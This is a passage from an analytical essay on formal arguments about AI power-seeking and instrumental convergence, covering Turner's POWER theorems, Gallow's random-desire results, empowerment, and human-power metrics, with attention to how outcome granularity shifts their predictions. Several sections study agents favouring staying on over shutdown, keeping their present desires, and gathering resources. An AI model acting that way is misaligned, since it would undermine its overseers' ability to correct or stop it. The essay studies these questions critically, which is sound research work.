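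Thorstad calls such facts motivationally inert, because the agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. In the 2024 version of the argument, Thorstad pointed out that this is also true of an agent that is uncertain about its reward, because its expected values already account for that uncertainty. The claim about "most" goals must therefore concern other agents that could easily have existed in its place, perhaps after slightly different training. But the model doesn't include training, so it can't show which values an agent could easily have had. Thorstad concludes that the claim needs assumptions about how agents learn and what they learn from.

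Turner once tried to connect permuted goals to probabilities by assuming that simpler goals are more likely. Under this assumption, each additional bit in the shortest program that computes a goal roughly halves the goal's probability. Adding a short routine that swaps certain states before looking up their values turns a program for a goal that favours shutdown into a program for a goal that favours staying on. If the routine takes c bits, the goals that favour staying on are together at least 2⁻ᶜ times as likely as the goals that favour shutdown.

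With c = 20, this guarantees only about a millionth of the probability. Turner acknowledged that the bound looks weak but expected the true figure to be much higher, because there are many other swaps and many other ways to write such goals. The same reasoning guarantees some probability for goals that favour Dreamland over the rooms, so it doesn't show which way an agent is likely to go. It also doesn't show that training tends to produce goals that are short to write down. Turner still considers the mathematics correct but no longer endorses the wider speculation that accompanied it.

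### From the interface to the agent's own concepts

Turner now has more serious doubts about the theorems. In a 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early presentation of the work, Turner called it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". The main problem is that the theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 essay, Turner explains that in modern training methods the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network's parameters. Suppose a program receives ten points whenever Pac-Man eats a dot. Training makes the moves that led to dots more likely, but the resulting program's goal might be to eat dots or to get a high score, or it might have useful habits and no goal. Turner thinks the original paper makes this mistake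 to a greater degree than the later work with Tadepalli, which also covers utility functions and learned behaviour.

The essay describes both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and compares this kind of reasoning with a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, consider a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are about 100 million possible pairs of numbers and about 20,000 possible sums. Almost all functions that give the right answers for the training examples give wrong answers for most other pairs. From counting functions, one would therefore expect the network to fail on new problems, but in practice it learns to add, because training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit.

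According to the same essay, a better argument would estimate how much of the space of possible parameters leads to each kind of behaviour, which Turner considers much harder than counting functions. Unlike a count of outcomes, this estimate wouldn't change if the researcher split "game over" into three endings on paper, because the split doesn't affect the network's parameters or how often training produces a network that runs into the ghost. The researcher would still have to decide which behaviours count as the same kind.

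A commenter, ricraz, had raised a similar objection years earlier. The commenter argued that instrumental convergence concerns an agent's learned goals and its behavior after training, and that the range of goals networks learn may look very different from the range of possible reward functions. For example, training might tend to produce agents that follow rules rather than plan for outcomes, and such agents could earn high rewards on almost any task without seeking power. ricraz also thought that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, because an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that ricraz had been right and that failing to listen had been a serious error.

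Turner still thinks the theorems are interesting, but as results about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology" instead of reward functions. An ontology here is the set of concepts an agent uses to represent the world when it plans. Turner and Tadepalli had already speculated that advanced training might produce agents with goals of this kind, and that different rewards would give them different goals. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

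If Turner's later view is right, engineers can't determine the relevant grain from the interface, which shows which inputs a program can tell apart but not which outcomes it distinguishes when it plans. A program that receives every pixel of the Pac-Man screen might still plan with a single concept of being eaten, in which case a thousand different "game over" screens are one outcome for its goals. A program's concepts can also make finer distinctions than its current input does. A program with a memory can distinguish two games that end on the same screen, and a sales chatbot that receives only text might plan around a customer's bank balance that the text never mentions. The grain is still a fact about the machine, as Turner originally argued, but finding it requires studying the trained program as well as its specification.

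Researchers could study this by varying a detail and checking whether the agent gives anything up for it. For instance, a Pac-Man program could choose between a final screen with a red border and one with a blue border, but have to give up one dot to get the red one. If the program never gives up a dot for either colour, under a wide range of conditions, a modeller has good reason to treat the two endings as one outcome. Researchers could also look for differences in the network's internal activity, but these would show only that the network distinguishes the colours, not that it prefers one. Thorstad also notes that even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

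Researchers could run Dreamland as an experiment by training many agents on different tasks, teaching them what lies behind each door, and letting them choose between the two rooms and a Dreamland with 1, 10 or 100 dreams. If the agents' learned goals resembled IID draws over states and the agents planned far ahead, the share entering Dreamland should be at least 20% with one dream, 71% with ten and 96% with a hundred. The share should not change with the number of dreams if the agents valued all the dreams alike, or if they chose doors out of habit without considering what was behind them. To tell these last two explanations apart, the researchers could put something the agents already seek into one of the dreams and see whether more agents enter Dreamland.

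## Copies that chance, not the agent, chooses between

Thorstad's Dreamland attracts an agent with IID goals because the agent can settle in whichever dream it values most. If chance picked the dream instead, listing more dreams would make Dreamland less attractive. The agent would value entering at the average of all the dreams, and the average of many independent values is rarely very high. Suppose there are four other final states and values are uniform between 0 and 1. If Dreamland contains a single dream, that dream is the best of the five final states with probability 1/5. With very many random dreams, the probability that entering is the best option falls almost to 1/16, because the dreams' average is close to 1/2 and all four alternatives must be worth less than that.

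Chance splits like this one matter a great deal for Gallow's results, because one of those results ranks acts by how much they leave to chance.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a function D that gives each world W a number. The worlds are all the ways things could be "for all Sia is in a position to know". If P_A(W) is the probability that W results from act A, the expected utility of A is

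Σ D(W) · P_A(W),

and Sia chooses the act for which this sum is highest. Gallow calls her desires "sampled randomly" if the values of different worlds are independent, have the same mean and are symmetrical about it. For one result he also assumes that every value comes from the same normal distribution, or bell curve. Desires of that kind are IID goals.

The choice between small and grand worlds can change how often an act is best. For example, a diner can order soup, order stew, or let the waiter toss a coin to decide. In small worlds, which record only the meal, the coin toss can never be better than both orders, because its value is the average of theirs. In grand worlds, which also record how the diner got the meal, the coin toss can be best, because some diners like soup most when it comes as a surprise. If values are normally distributed, the coin toss is best for about 30% of goals.

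Gallow, who prefers grand worlds for the debate about AI, notes that many formal studies of instrumental convergence assume small ones.

### What holds for any single decision

Gallow first considers decisions in which Sia acts only once. He proves that if her desires are sampled randomly, then for any two acts A and B, she is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. This is because every set of desires has a mirror image, in which each value is reflected about the mean, so that a world 3 points above the mean moves to 3 points below it. The mirror image is exactly as likely as the original, and it reverses every preference between two acts. The result holds for any list of worlds, small or grand.

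It follows that no act in a one-off decision can be uniquely best with a probability above 1/2, since it would have to beat each of its rivals. Gallow therefore sets a low threshold for convergence, counting an act as a convergent means if Sia chooses it from n acts with a probability above 1/n.

However, the result needs the symmetry condition. Tarsney, who doesn't assume it, describes agents that are "hard to please" because they find most outcomes about equally bad. As a rough model, let each outcome be worth 10 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing. Two sure outcomes are then equally likely to be the better one. If a modeller splits one of them by chance into two equally likely outcomes, it becomes the better one for 17.1% of goals and the worse one for 9.9%, and the two tie for the rest. If the modeller splits it into a great many equally likely outcomes instead, its value is nearly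 always close to 1, and it is the better one for about 90% of goals. For these agents, even a comparison between two acts depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes.

With random sampling, Gallow also finds a minimum probability for each act. In a grand-world decision between n acts, each one is best with probability at least

1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

An act beats any single rival with probability 1/2. An act that has beaten one rival probably has a high value, so it is at least as likely to beat the next. The probability of beating all n − 1 rivals is therefore at least (1/2)^(n − 1). This minimum is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and about 0.1% for eleven. The argument requires that different acts never lead to the same world. The coin toss has no such minimum in the small-world version of the menu.

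### Acts that leave less to chance

With three or more acts, some can be likelier to come out best than others. Gallow shows that, with normal sampling in a grand-world decision, what matters is the magnitude of an act's probabilities:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²).

An act that leads to one world for certain has a magnitude of 1. A fair coin toss between two worlds has a magnitude of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, and an equal chance of each of three worlds has a magnitude of about 0.58. Dividing 1 by the square of the magnitude gives the ecologists' index of diversity, which is the effective number of worlds. In these three cases it is one, two and three.

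For someone who doesn't know Sia's desires, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to the act's magnitude. The coin toss averages two independent values, so its expected utility is less likely to be very high or very low than that of a sure act. The sure act is therefore more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts with different magnitudes have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best.

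Gallow doubts that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list. If Sia improves her own mind, she may leave more to chance, because she can't know what she will choose afterwards. If she is a disruptive agent, even staying alive may leave more to chance than dying. A world without humans might be more predictable, but a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded. These doubts are reasonable, but we need a list of worlds before we can judge how much an act leaves to chance.

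Suppose Sia can have tea for certain or choose either of two coin tosses, each between two other drinks. Tea has a magnitude of 1 and is best with a probability of about 37%, compared with 32% for each coin toss. Now suppose that whoever serves the tea also turns over a card from a shuffled pack. A modeller who records the suit splits the tea world by chance into four equally likely worlds, and the magnitude of ordering tea falls to

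√(4 × (¼)²) = 0.5.

This is below 0.71, so the order reverses. Tea is now best with a probability of about 30%, and each coin toss with about 35%.

If the modeller splits every world on the list into k equally likely ones, every magnitude shrinks by a factor of √k, but their ratios and the probabilities stay the same. As with chosen splits, only uneven splitting changes the prediction.

Chance splits can change the probability that an act is best only within limits. Splitting one act's worlds ever more finely pushes its expected utility towards the mean, so it is best only when every rival falls below the mean. The probability of this approaches Gallow's minimum of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Splitting all the rivals instead pushes the act's probability of being best up towards 1/2. With three acts, a modeller can therefore move this probability between 25% and 50%, whereas splitting acts into copies that the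 agent chooses between can produce any fraction between 0 and 1.

### Birds and benches

We can compare the two kinds of split using the garden from the earlier example. The agent can go left to the garden, or go right and pick the kitchen or the library. With IID uniform values, the garden is best with probability 1/3. This time the modeller also records which of k equally common birds is singing in the garden when the agent arrives. The agent can't influence which bird is singing, so the value G of going to the garden is the average of k independent values.

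The kitchen and the library are both worth less than G with probability G². The probability that the garden is best is therefore the average of G², which equals the square of G's mean plus its variance. The mean is 1/2. The variance of a single uniform value is 1/12, and averaging k of them divides it by k. The garden is therefore best with probability

1/4 + 1/(12k).

| Outcomes listed for the garden (k) | Garden best if chance picks the bird | Garden best if the agent picks the bench |
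|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 (33%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| 2 | 7/24 (29%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| 3 | 5/18 (28%) | 3/5 (60%) |
| 8 | 25/96 (26%) | 4/5 (80%) |
| 98 | 295/1176 (25%) | 49/50 (98%) |

Adding detail to the garden may make it look more or less attractive, depending on whether the agent controls the detail. If the modeller also splits the kitchen and the library into k equally likely chance outcomes each, all three places have the same distribution of values and the garden's share returns to 1/3.

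Chance splits can also change POWER. The average value of going to the garden stays at 1/2 however many birds the modeller lists, but splitting places lowers the value of a choice between them. If the modeller splits the kitchen and the library into two outcomes each, with chance deciding which occurs, the POWER after going right drops from 2/3 to 37/60, or about 0.62. The agent still picks the better room, but gains less by doing so because the rooms now tend to differ less in value.

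Adding copies that chance chooses between can reverse which of two options has more POWER. Suppose the left-hand door leads to two rooms and the right-hand door leads to three gardens. POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, and going right is best with probability 60%. If the modeller splits each garden into three outcomes that differ only in which bird is there, and chance chooses the bird, POWER on the right falls to about 0.64 and the probability that right is best falls to about 43%, even though the agent can still reach three places on the right and only two on the left.

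### As fine as the agent can tell apart

Gallow could reply by appealing to his definition of a world. If worlds are the ways things could be for all Sia knows, the modeller isn't free to ignore the card or the birds. There are four tea worlds if Sia is unsure which suit will turn up, and one if she is sure. In a discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow added that a world includes all of history and every region of space. The grain would then depend on what Sia can distinguish, much as Turner argued that it depends on the interface between an agent and its environment.

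This settles how many worlds there are, but it makes the bias against chance very hard to apply. If worlds are complete histories, every real act could lead to an enormous number of them, so every magnitude is tiny and only the ratios matter. Each additional detail that is as uncertain as a coin toss, and independent of the others, divides an act's magnitude by √2, so ten such details divide it by 32. If three acts are otherwise alike, adding ten details to one of them lowers its probability from 33% almost to its minimum of 25%. Feeding pigeons may well involve more unsettled details than reading a book, since it is uncertain which pigeon will get which crumb. But that difference seems unlikely to be good evidence about whether an unknown agent would rather read.

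The prediction would also depend on what Sia knows about trivial matters. If she could look at the top card before ordering, tea would again lead to a single world, and the probability of tea would rise from 30% to 37%. Unlike recording the card, looking at it really changes her situation, but it seems unlikely to make most agents like tea more.

Sia also might not care about every difference she can detect. If all four tea worlds kept the value of the original one, the split would make no difference. Gallow's independence condition rules this out, but several commenters on the draft found the condition implausible because similar worlds should have similar values. His theorem still holds for any list of worlds that meets its conditions. But showing that Sia is biased against a particular act requires a list, and no one could write down every world that a real agent can tell apart.

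### Choices that lead to further choices

Gallow finds a different bias in decisions with several steps. In his game "Take or Wait?", Sia sees a new prize every day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. She is very likely to wait on the first day, for a reason that depends on how she plans. A "resolute" agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, and nearly all the plans begin with waiting. A "sophisticated" agent works out what she would choose later and compares today's prize with the best of the rest, which is probably better. If there are three prizes with independent and identically distributed values, either kind of agent takes the first one with probability 1/3.

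Gallow stipulates, "just to fix ideas", that the worlds here record only Sia's choices and the prize she gets, so every plan leaves equally little to chance. Suppose instead that, if Sia waits on the first day, the host tosses a coin that doesn't affect the prizes, and that the worlds also record how it lands. If the host keeps the result secret until the end, each later prize corresponds to two worlds, and the coin determines which one Sia ends up in. With uniform values, the probability that she takes the first prize rises from 1/3 to 23/60, or about 38%.

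If the host shows Sia the coin, she can plan to take one prize after heads and another after tails. This raises the number of plans that begin with waiting from two to four, but those plans leave more to chance than taking the first prize does. With uniform values, the two effects cancel. The value of waiting is the average of two maximums, each with a mean of 2/3, so she takes the first prize with probability 1/3, as she would without a coin. She waits with probability 2/3, even though four of the five plans begin with waiting. Counting plans gives the right probability only when each plan leads to a single world of its own.

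A bias towards further choices can lead Sia to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Even if she can play at most twice, and the value of each ending is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, playing the first round is best for about 63% of goals. Death is then no worse on average than living, and playing makes more outcomes available. Sia therefore tends to favour acts that might lead to more choices.

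Similar reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's present desires. Gallow imagines that Sia will later choose between a and b, but can first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. In small worlds, which record only whether she ends up with a or b, changing her desires is worse than keeping them if she now prefers b, and makes no difference if she prefers a. In grand worlds, she compares "a with new desires" with the better of "a with old desires" and "b with old desires". If her values for these three outcomes are IID, she keeps her old desires with probability 2/3. She is biased toward keeping her desires in both small and grand worlds, but only in grand worlds can she welcome the change for its own sake.

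### Single plans and classes of plans

Gallow concludes that most of the means on Bostrom's list are not convergent, and that a Sia with random desires has no better than an even chance of promoting her own survival, gathering resources or developing technology. A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that this doesn't follow. In a decision with many steps, the equal-odds theorem compares one complete plan with another, but the instrumental convergence thesis is about whole classes of plans, such as all plans with the step "improve technology". Even if any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, almost all of the best plans might begin with that step.

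This is logically correct. Going to the garden, going to the kitchen and going to the library are three plans, and in any pair, each is equally likely to be the better one. But two of the three begin by going right, so the agent goes right with probability 2/3. In the stop/go machine with screens as outcomes, "stop" is equally likely to be better or worse than each of the eight sequences after "go", but "go" is optimal with probability 8/9. The commenter suggested asking instead whether a particular first action, out of n, is chosen with probability above 1/n.

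Gallow replied that two competing biases affect power-seeking plans. There are more of these plans, so one of them is more likely to be best, but they are also less predictable. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a realistic case. His treatment of "Take or Wait?" already compares first actions rather than complete plans, so the disagreement is more about what the equal-odds theorem can show than about method. The theorem can't show that Sia has no more than even odds of seeking technology, because that is a claim about a class.

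Tarsney reads Gallow's argument as showing that convergent power-seeking lacks support, not as a case against it. Tarsney compares everything one position makes available with everything another does. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who work on the risks of AI, also treat the question as open. They note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI system's goals, and suggest that assuming more about its environment, for example that people often destroy and replace such systems, could give stronger results. Thorstad concludes, more sceptically, that no one can show without substantive assumptions about what agents are like that they will seek power in a troubling sense.

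Tarsney also suggests that preferences about one's own acts need not remove a tendency to seek power, since an unknown agent is as likely to enjoy power-seeking as to dislike it. This is true if the agent adds its liking or dislike for the act to the value of what the act leads to. Suppose the agent with the two doors gets a random bonus for going right, and the bonus is as likely to be positive as negative. The agent is still more likely to go right, although the probability falls towards 1/2 as the typical bonus grows. But if the modeller draws a new IID value for every world that records an act, a log of later actions can remove the tendency, as it did in the stop/go machine.

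Comparing classes of plans addresses the right question, but it brings back the problem of how to count, because the result depends on the grain of the description. With random sampling, two single plans have even odds under any description, but the odds between two classes depend on how many plans each contains. If a modeller splits the garden into three benches, the class of plans that begin by going left has three members instead of one.

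The commenter tried to avoid this problem with a deterministic model in which neither of Gallow's biases applies. A world is a list of 1,000 numbers that changes over a million steps. Each action raises or lowers one number by 0.01, or by 0.1 once the agent has improved its technology. The number of available actions stays the same. The commenter drew the agent's goal at random over entire histories, and expected most goals to favour improving technology early.

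A smaller version shows what this relies on. An agent starts at 0 on a line and has ten moves. It can make ten moves of 0.01 in either direction, or spend its first move on technology and then make nine moves of 0.1. Small moves can take it to 11 final positions between −0.1 and 0.1, and large moves can take it to 10 between −0.9 and 0.9. Two positions can be reached either way, so there are 19 in total. If the positions have IID values, there is a 9/19 (47%) chance that only small moves can reach the best one and an 8/19 (42%) chance that only large moves can, so technology is slightly the worse choice.

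Now suppose the agent wants to finish as close as possible to a target, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Technology is strictly better for 80% of targets and small moves are strictly better for 9%. The positions on each list are the same as before, but reaching further is now an advantage because nearby positions have similar values and distant ones can have very different values. The commenter suggested drawing goals from a Gaussian process, which usually gives neighbouring points similar values, or from any similarly uninformative distribution, and admitted that the result depends "a little" on that distribution. In the small version, the choice of distribution determines which action most goals favour.

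## Empowerment: information from actions to observations

Unlike POWER and optimality probability, empowerment doesn't require a distribution of goals, because it measures only how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a general-purpose drive that could guide an animal or a robot in any environment. One of their inspirations was the board game Othello, where players do better on average if they keep more moves open. They used information theory instead of just counting moves, to account for the fact that different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

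### Mutual information and channel capacity

Suppose an agent has two buttons and a lamp that can turn red or green. Entropy measures how uncertain the colour is:

H(S′) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where S′ is the later observation and p(s) is the probability that it is s. If both colours are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one is certain, it is 0. The mutual information between the action A and the observation S′ is the amount by which learning the action reduces this uncertainty:

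I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

If the left button always turns the lamp red, the right button always turns it green, and the agent presses each half the time, the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the lamp shows the correct colour only 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour remain once the button is known, so the mutual information is about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

An agent that always presses left has a mutual information of 0, even if both buttons work. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure what an agent could do rather than what it does, so they took the highest value that any mix of actions can give:

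E = max I(A; S′), over all probability distributions p(a).

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a communication channel. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions to its sensors, and A can be a sequence of actions.

In a deterministic world, the action settles the observation, so H(S′ | A) is 0 and the mutual information is just H(S′). This is highest when all the reachable observations are equally likely. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, the result is

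E = log₂ n,

where n is the number of observations that the agent can reach and tell apart. Without chance, empowerment is therefore a count of distinguishable results on a logarithmic scale.

### Copies, splits and mergers

Listing an action twice does not change an agent's empowerment. If two buttons are connected to the same wire, pressing either one leads to the same observations with the same probabilities, so knowing which one the agent pressed gives no further information about the result. Replacing the duplicate with the original in any mix of actions leaves the mutual information unchanged, so the maximum stays the same. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating such actions as "just one logical action".

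A chance split also changes nothing, provided that the added detail N is independent of the action once we know the original result. The mutual information with the finer result is

I(A; S′, N) = I(A; S′) + I(A; N | S′),

and the last term is 0. Recording which bird is singing in the garden therefore adds no empowerment. But suppose the garden has two gates, and a robin is singing 90% of the time when the agent uses the front gate and 10% of the time when it uses the back gate. The bird now carries information about the agent's choice, and recording it adds up to 0.53 bits, as in the case of the unreliable lamp.

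The last term of the same equation can't be negative, so splitting an outcome into several that the agent can choose between can raise empowerment but can't lower it. For an agent already in the garden, counting three benches as separate outcomes instead of counting the garden as one raises empowerment from 0 to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Merging outcomes reverses the split, so it can lower empowerment but can't raise it.

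For the stop/go machine, these rules give the following values in bits.

| What the machine observes | After "go" | After "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| Running or stopped | 0 | 0 |
| Last screen | 1 | 0 |
| Sequence of screens | 3 | 0 |
| Sequence of screens, and which half has a speck of dust | 3 | 0 |
| Sequence of screens and presses | 3 | 3 |

As with POWER, an action log removes the difference between the two positions. The second 0 button has no effect in the first four rows, but if the log distinguishes the two 0 buttons, there are 27 possible histories and empowerment rises to 4.75 bits.

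### Whose observations count

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate the problem of deciding when two results differ by asking whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the reader's sensations during the turn also count. Klyubin and colleagues resolve this by defining what an agent does solely by what it perceives. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives any effect of it.

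This ties the description to the agent's sensors, much as Turner tied it to the interface, but the observations can still include a log of the agent's own actions. A person who feels their own hands move has a partial action log, and so does a machine that remembers which buttons it pressed. Klyubin and colleagues allow the observation to be a single reading at the end, a sequence of readings, or a set of readings that includes the agent's memory. With memory included, the stop/go machine has 3 bits of empowerment after "stop" even if its screen stays blank. A machine with no influence on anything outside itself could therefore have plenty of empowerment, which fits badly with the view of Salge and colleagues that zero empowerment is equivalent to death.

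An experiment by Klyubin and colleagues shows how much empowerment depends on the sensor. They placed a source on an infinite grid, and its signal weakened with distance. An agent could stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells, and its sensor reported which of up to 20 sampled cells around it had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm searched for the sensor layout that gave the most empowerment over four steps. The best layout gave 4.322 bits, or log₂ 20, for an agent starting at the source, but 2.807 bits, or log₂ 7, for one starting 20 cells away along each axis.

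An agent on this grid can reach 41 cells in four steps from any starting point. If its sensor reported its exact cell, its empowerment would be log₂ 41, or about 5.36 bits, everywhere. The difference in empowerment between places therefore comes entirely from the sensor. Replacing a robot's sensor really changes the robot, but a modeller who computes empowerment from exact positions when the robot senses only a signal describes a different agent.

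In a second experiment, the researchers kept a sensor with 16 possible readings and evolved the agent's moves instead. Near the source, four kinds of move were enough for the full 4 bits. At the three most distant starting points, the best result was again 2.807 bits. Allowing longer jumps gave 4 bits everywhere.

### How far ahead to look

Salge and colleagues describe a 10 × 10 maze in which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Moving into a wall has no effect. Five steps allow 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of actions, but different sequences often end in the same cell. In a large open space, the agent could reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits of empowerment. At the end of a long corridor, it could reach only six, which gives 2.58 bits.

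If the agent's whole path counts as the outcome, instead of only its final cell, empowerment is 11.61 bits in the open and 6.58 bits in the corridor. If the attempted moves count too, it is 11.61 bits in both places, because walls don't limit which moves the agent can attempt.

A long enough horizon, or number of steps, can also remove the difference between positions. With one step, the agent has 2.32 bits of empowerment in the open and 1 bit at the end of the corridor. If all 100 cells of the maze are connected, an agent with enough steps can reach every cell from any position, so its empowerment, counted by final cell, is always 6.64 bits. A short horizon makes the measure sensitive to nearby walls, while over a very long one, only changes that the agent can't undo affect it.

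Empowerment also depends on how finely the model describes the present. Suppose an agent can press a switch that turns a lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on. If the model records the lamp's present state, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't, and both states are equally likely, the lamp ends up on half the time whether or not the agent presses the switch, so empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues note that distinguishing more present states never lowers average empowerment.

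For continuous quantities, such as a robot's position, the modeller must also choose how finely to distinguish values. Without noise, a robot could produce infinitely many distinguishable positions, and its empowerment could be infinite. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the observations and uses a "sensor" matrix to select which parts of the state count. The amount of noise then determines how close two positions can be and still be told apart. In a standard model of such a channel, halving the noise adds about one bit for each quantity that the agent controls well, so a robot that can move in two dimensions gains about two bits and a robot on a rail gains about one. Switching from metres to centimetres also changes the result if the modeller doesn't rescale the noise.

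### Influence over things nobody wants

Because empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's goals, it can be high even when the agent can't do anything it cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can let a person either flip any of seven switches irrelevant to their goals or attain any one of four possible goals. Over three steps, the switches give the person 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, because at each step they can flip one of the seven or do nothing. The useful option gives them log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits, because they can attain any of four goals at any of three steps, or none. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches.

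These figures count whole histories. If only the final state counted, the person could produce 64 patterns of switches (6 bits), compared with five results (2.32 bits) with the useful option. The gap would be smaller, but the robot would still choose the switches. Merging all the patterns into one outcome would make the robot choose the useful option, but doing so requires knowing that nobody cares about the switches.

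Mutual information also stays the same when someone renames the results, which is usually an advantage. But it also stays the same when someone changes which result each action produces by swapping them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person with two possible goals and an interface that produces the intended one 90% of the time. They then swap the wiring, so that pursuing either goal can only produce the other. An observer can learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the results in both cases, even though the person never gets what they want after the swap.

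For monitoring real systems, the same researchers propose a lower bound on this information that takes account of whether people attain their goals. If people always succeed, the bound is log₂(N/K), where N is the number of goals on the list and K is the average number of them that a result satisfies. With four separate goals, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Listing every goal twice doubles both N and K, so the bound stays the same. Uneven duplication changes it. With two goals the bound is 1 bit, but listing just one of them twice lowers it to 0.85 bits. Splitting each of four goals into two that people can choose between raises the bound from 2 bits to 3. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different set of goals gives different numbers.

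### Approximations used to train assistants

Some recent work replaces the maximum with "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. Unlike the maximum, this measure can change when actions are duplicated. An agent that presses 0 and 1 equally often has an effective empowerment of 1 bit. If its program has a second 0 button and it presses all three equally often, two thirds of its presses produce 0, and its effective empowerment falls to 0.92 bits.

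*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that learns to suggest text that would have given the human little empowerment to write. Because exact empowerment is hard to compute, the method uses an upper bound, the entropy of the human's next action, estimated by a language model. The bound is valid, but duplicate actions move it in the wrong direction. For the agent with three buttons, it rises from 1 bit to 1.58 while effective empowerment falls. Similarly, when a writer is equally likely to write "big" or "large", the choice adds a full bit to the bound, even if it affects nothing that follows.

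Empowerment can also help detect harm to third parties. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) finds that helping one person can disempower a bystander, and measures this through reductions in empowerment. Unlike differences in POWER, differences in empowerment stay the same when the modeller divides every reachable place into the same number of parts. Suppose an assistant's work cuts the places a bystander can reach from eight to four. The bystander loses log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and the loss is still 1 bit if the modeller divides every place into four. But if the modeller divides only the four places that remain open, the loss is log₂ 20 − log₂ 16, or about 0.32 bits.

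### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back. Their measure of a person's power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the person's possible goals and V(g) is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ is above 1, and usually 2, so that reliable success counts for more. The measure has a close relation to empowerment. If ζ were 1, every outcome were a separate goal and the person always chose the best action, W would be at least as high as empowerment in a one-step decision. For the lamp that shows the right colour 90% of the time, W would be log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, compared with an empowerment of 0.53.

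As a first test, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. Every open cell was a possible goal for the person. Without being told the person's goal, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Dividing the cells more finely probably wouldn't change this behaviour, since unlocking the door adds reachable cells without removing any.

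The researchers require that renaming the goals make no difference, and Heitzig and Potham (2026) add that including an unattainable goal should change nothing. Both conditions hold, because the formula doesn't use names and an unattainable goal adds 0 to the sum. But neither condition covers copying an action or splitting an attainable goal.

Copies of actions would make no difference if people always chose the best action, but Heitzig and Potham assume that people make mistakes. Suppose a person has one button for each of two goals and is ten times as likely to press any given right button as any given wrong one. With ζ = 2, their power is 0.73 bits. If the model lists the first button ten times, the person almost always attains the first goal but attains the second only half the time, and their power falls to 0.30 bits. The lower figure is reasonable if the person really faces eleven buttons,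 but not if the copies exist only in the model.

Splitting outcomes by chance events can lower measured power even for people who never make mistakes. The person in the earlier example can choose among eight certain outcomes and has 3 bits of power. If an unseen coin is tossed and the modeller treats each combination of outcome and coin toss as a separate goal, there are sixteen goals, each attainable with probability ½. The person's power is then log₂(16 × ¼) = 2 bits, and recording four coins would lower it to −1. Empowerment would stay at 3 bits in both cases. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by allowing a goal to be a set of outcomes. The modeller can then keep the original eight goals and ignore the coin, so each goal is still certain and the person still has 3 bits of power. The same paper warns in a footnote that goals consisting of single states "would not behave well under world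 model refinements".

The way a modeller divides outcomes can change how a robot treats people. Heitzig and Potham designed their objective to protect a person's last real choice. In its simplest form, the robot tries to reduce the sum of 2^(−W) over all people. In the example here, 2^(−W) is one divided by the number of outcomes a person can choose between. Suppose Ann and Bob can each choose between two rooms, and the robot could take one room from Ann and give Bob a third. This would raise the sum from ½ + ½ = 1 to 1 + ⅓, so the robot leaves Ann's rooms alone. If the modeller instead lists four seats in each of Ann's rooms but none in Bob's, taking a room from Ann lowers the sum from ⅛ + ½ = 0.625 to ¼ + ⅓, or about 0.583, so the robot takes the room.

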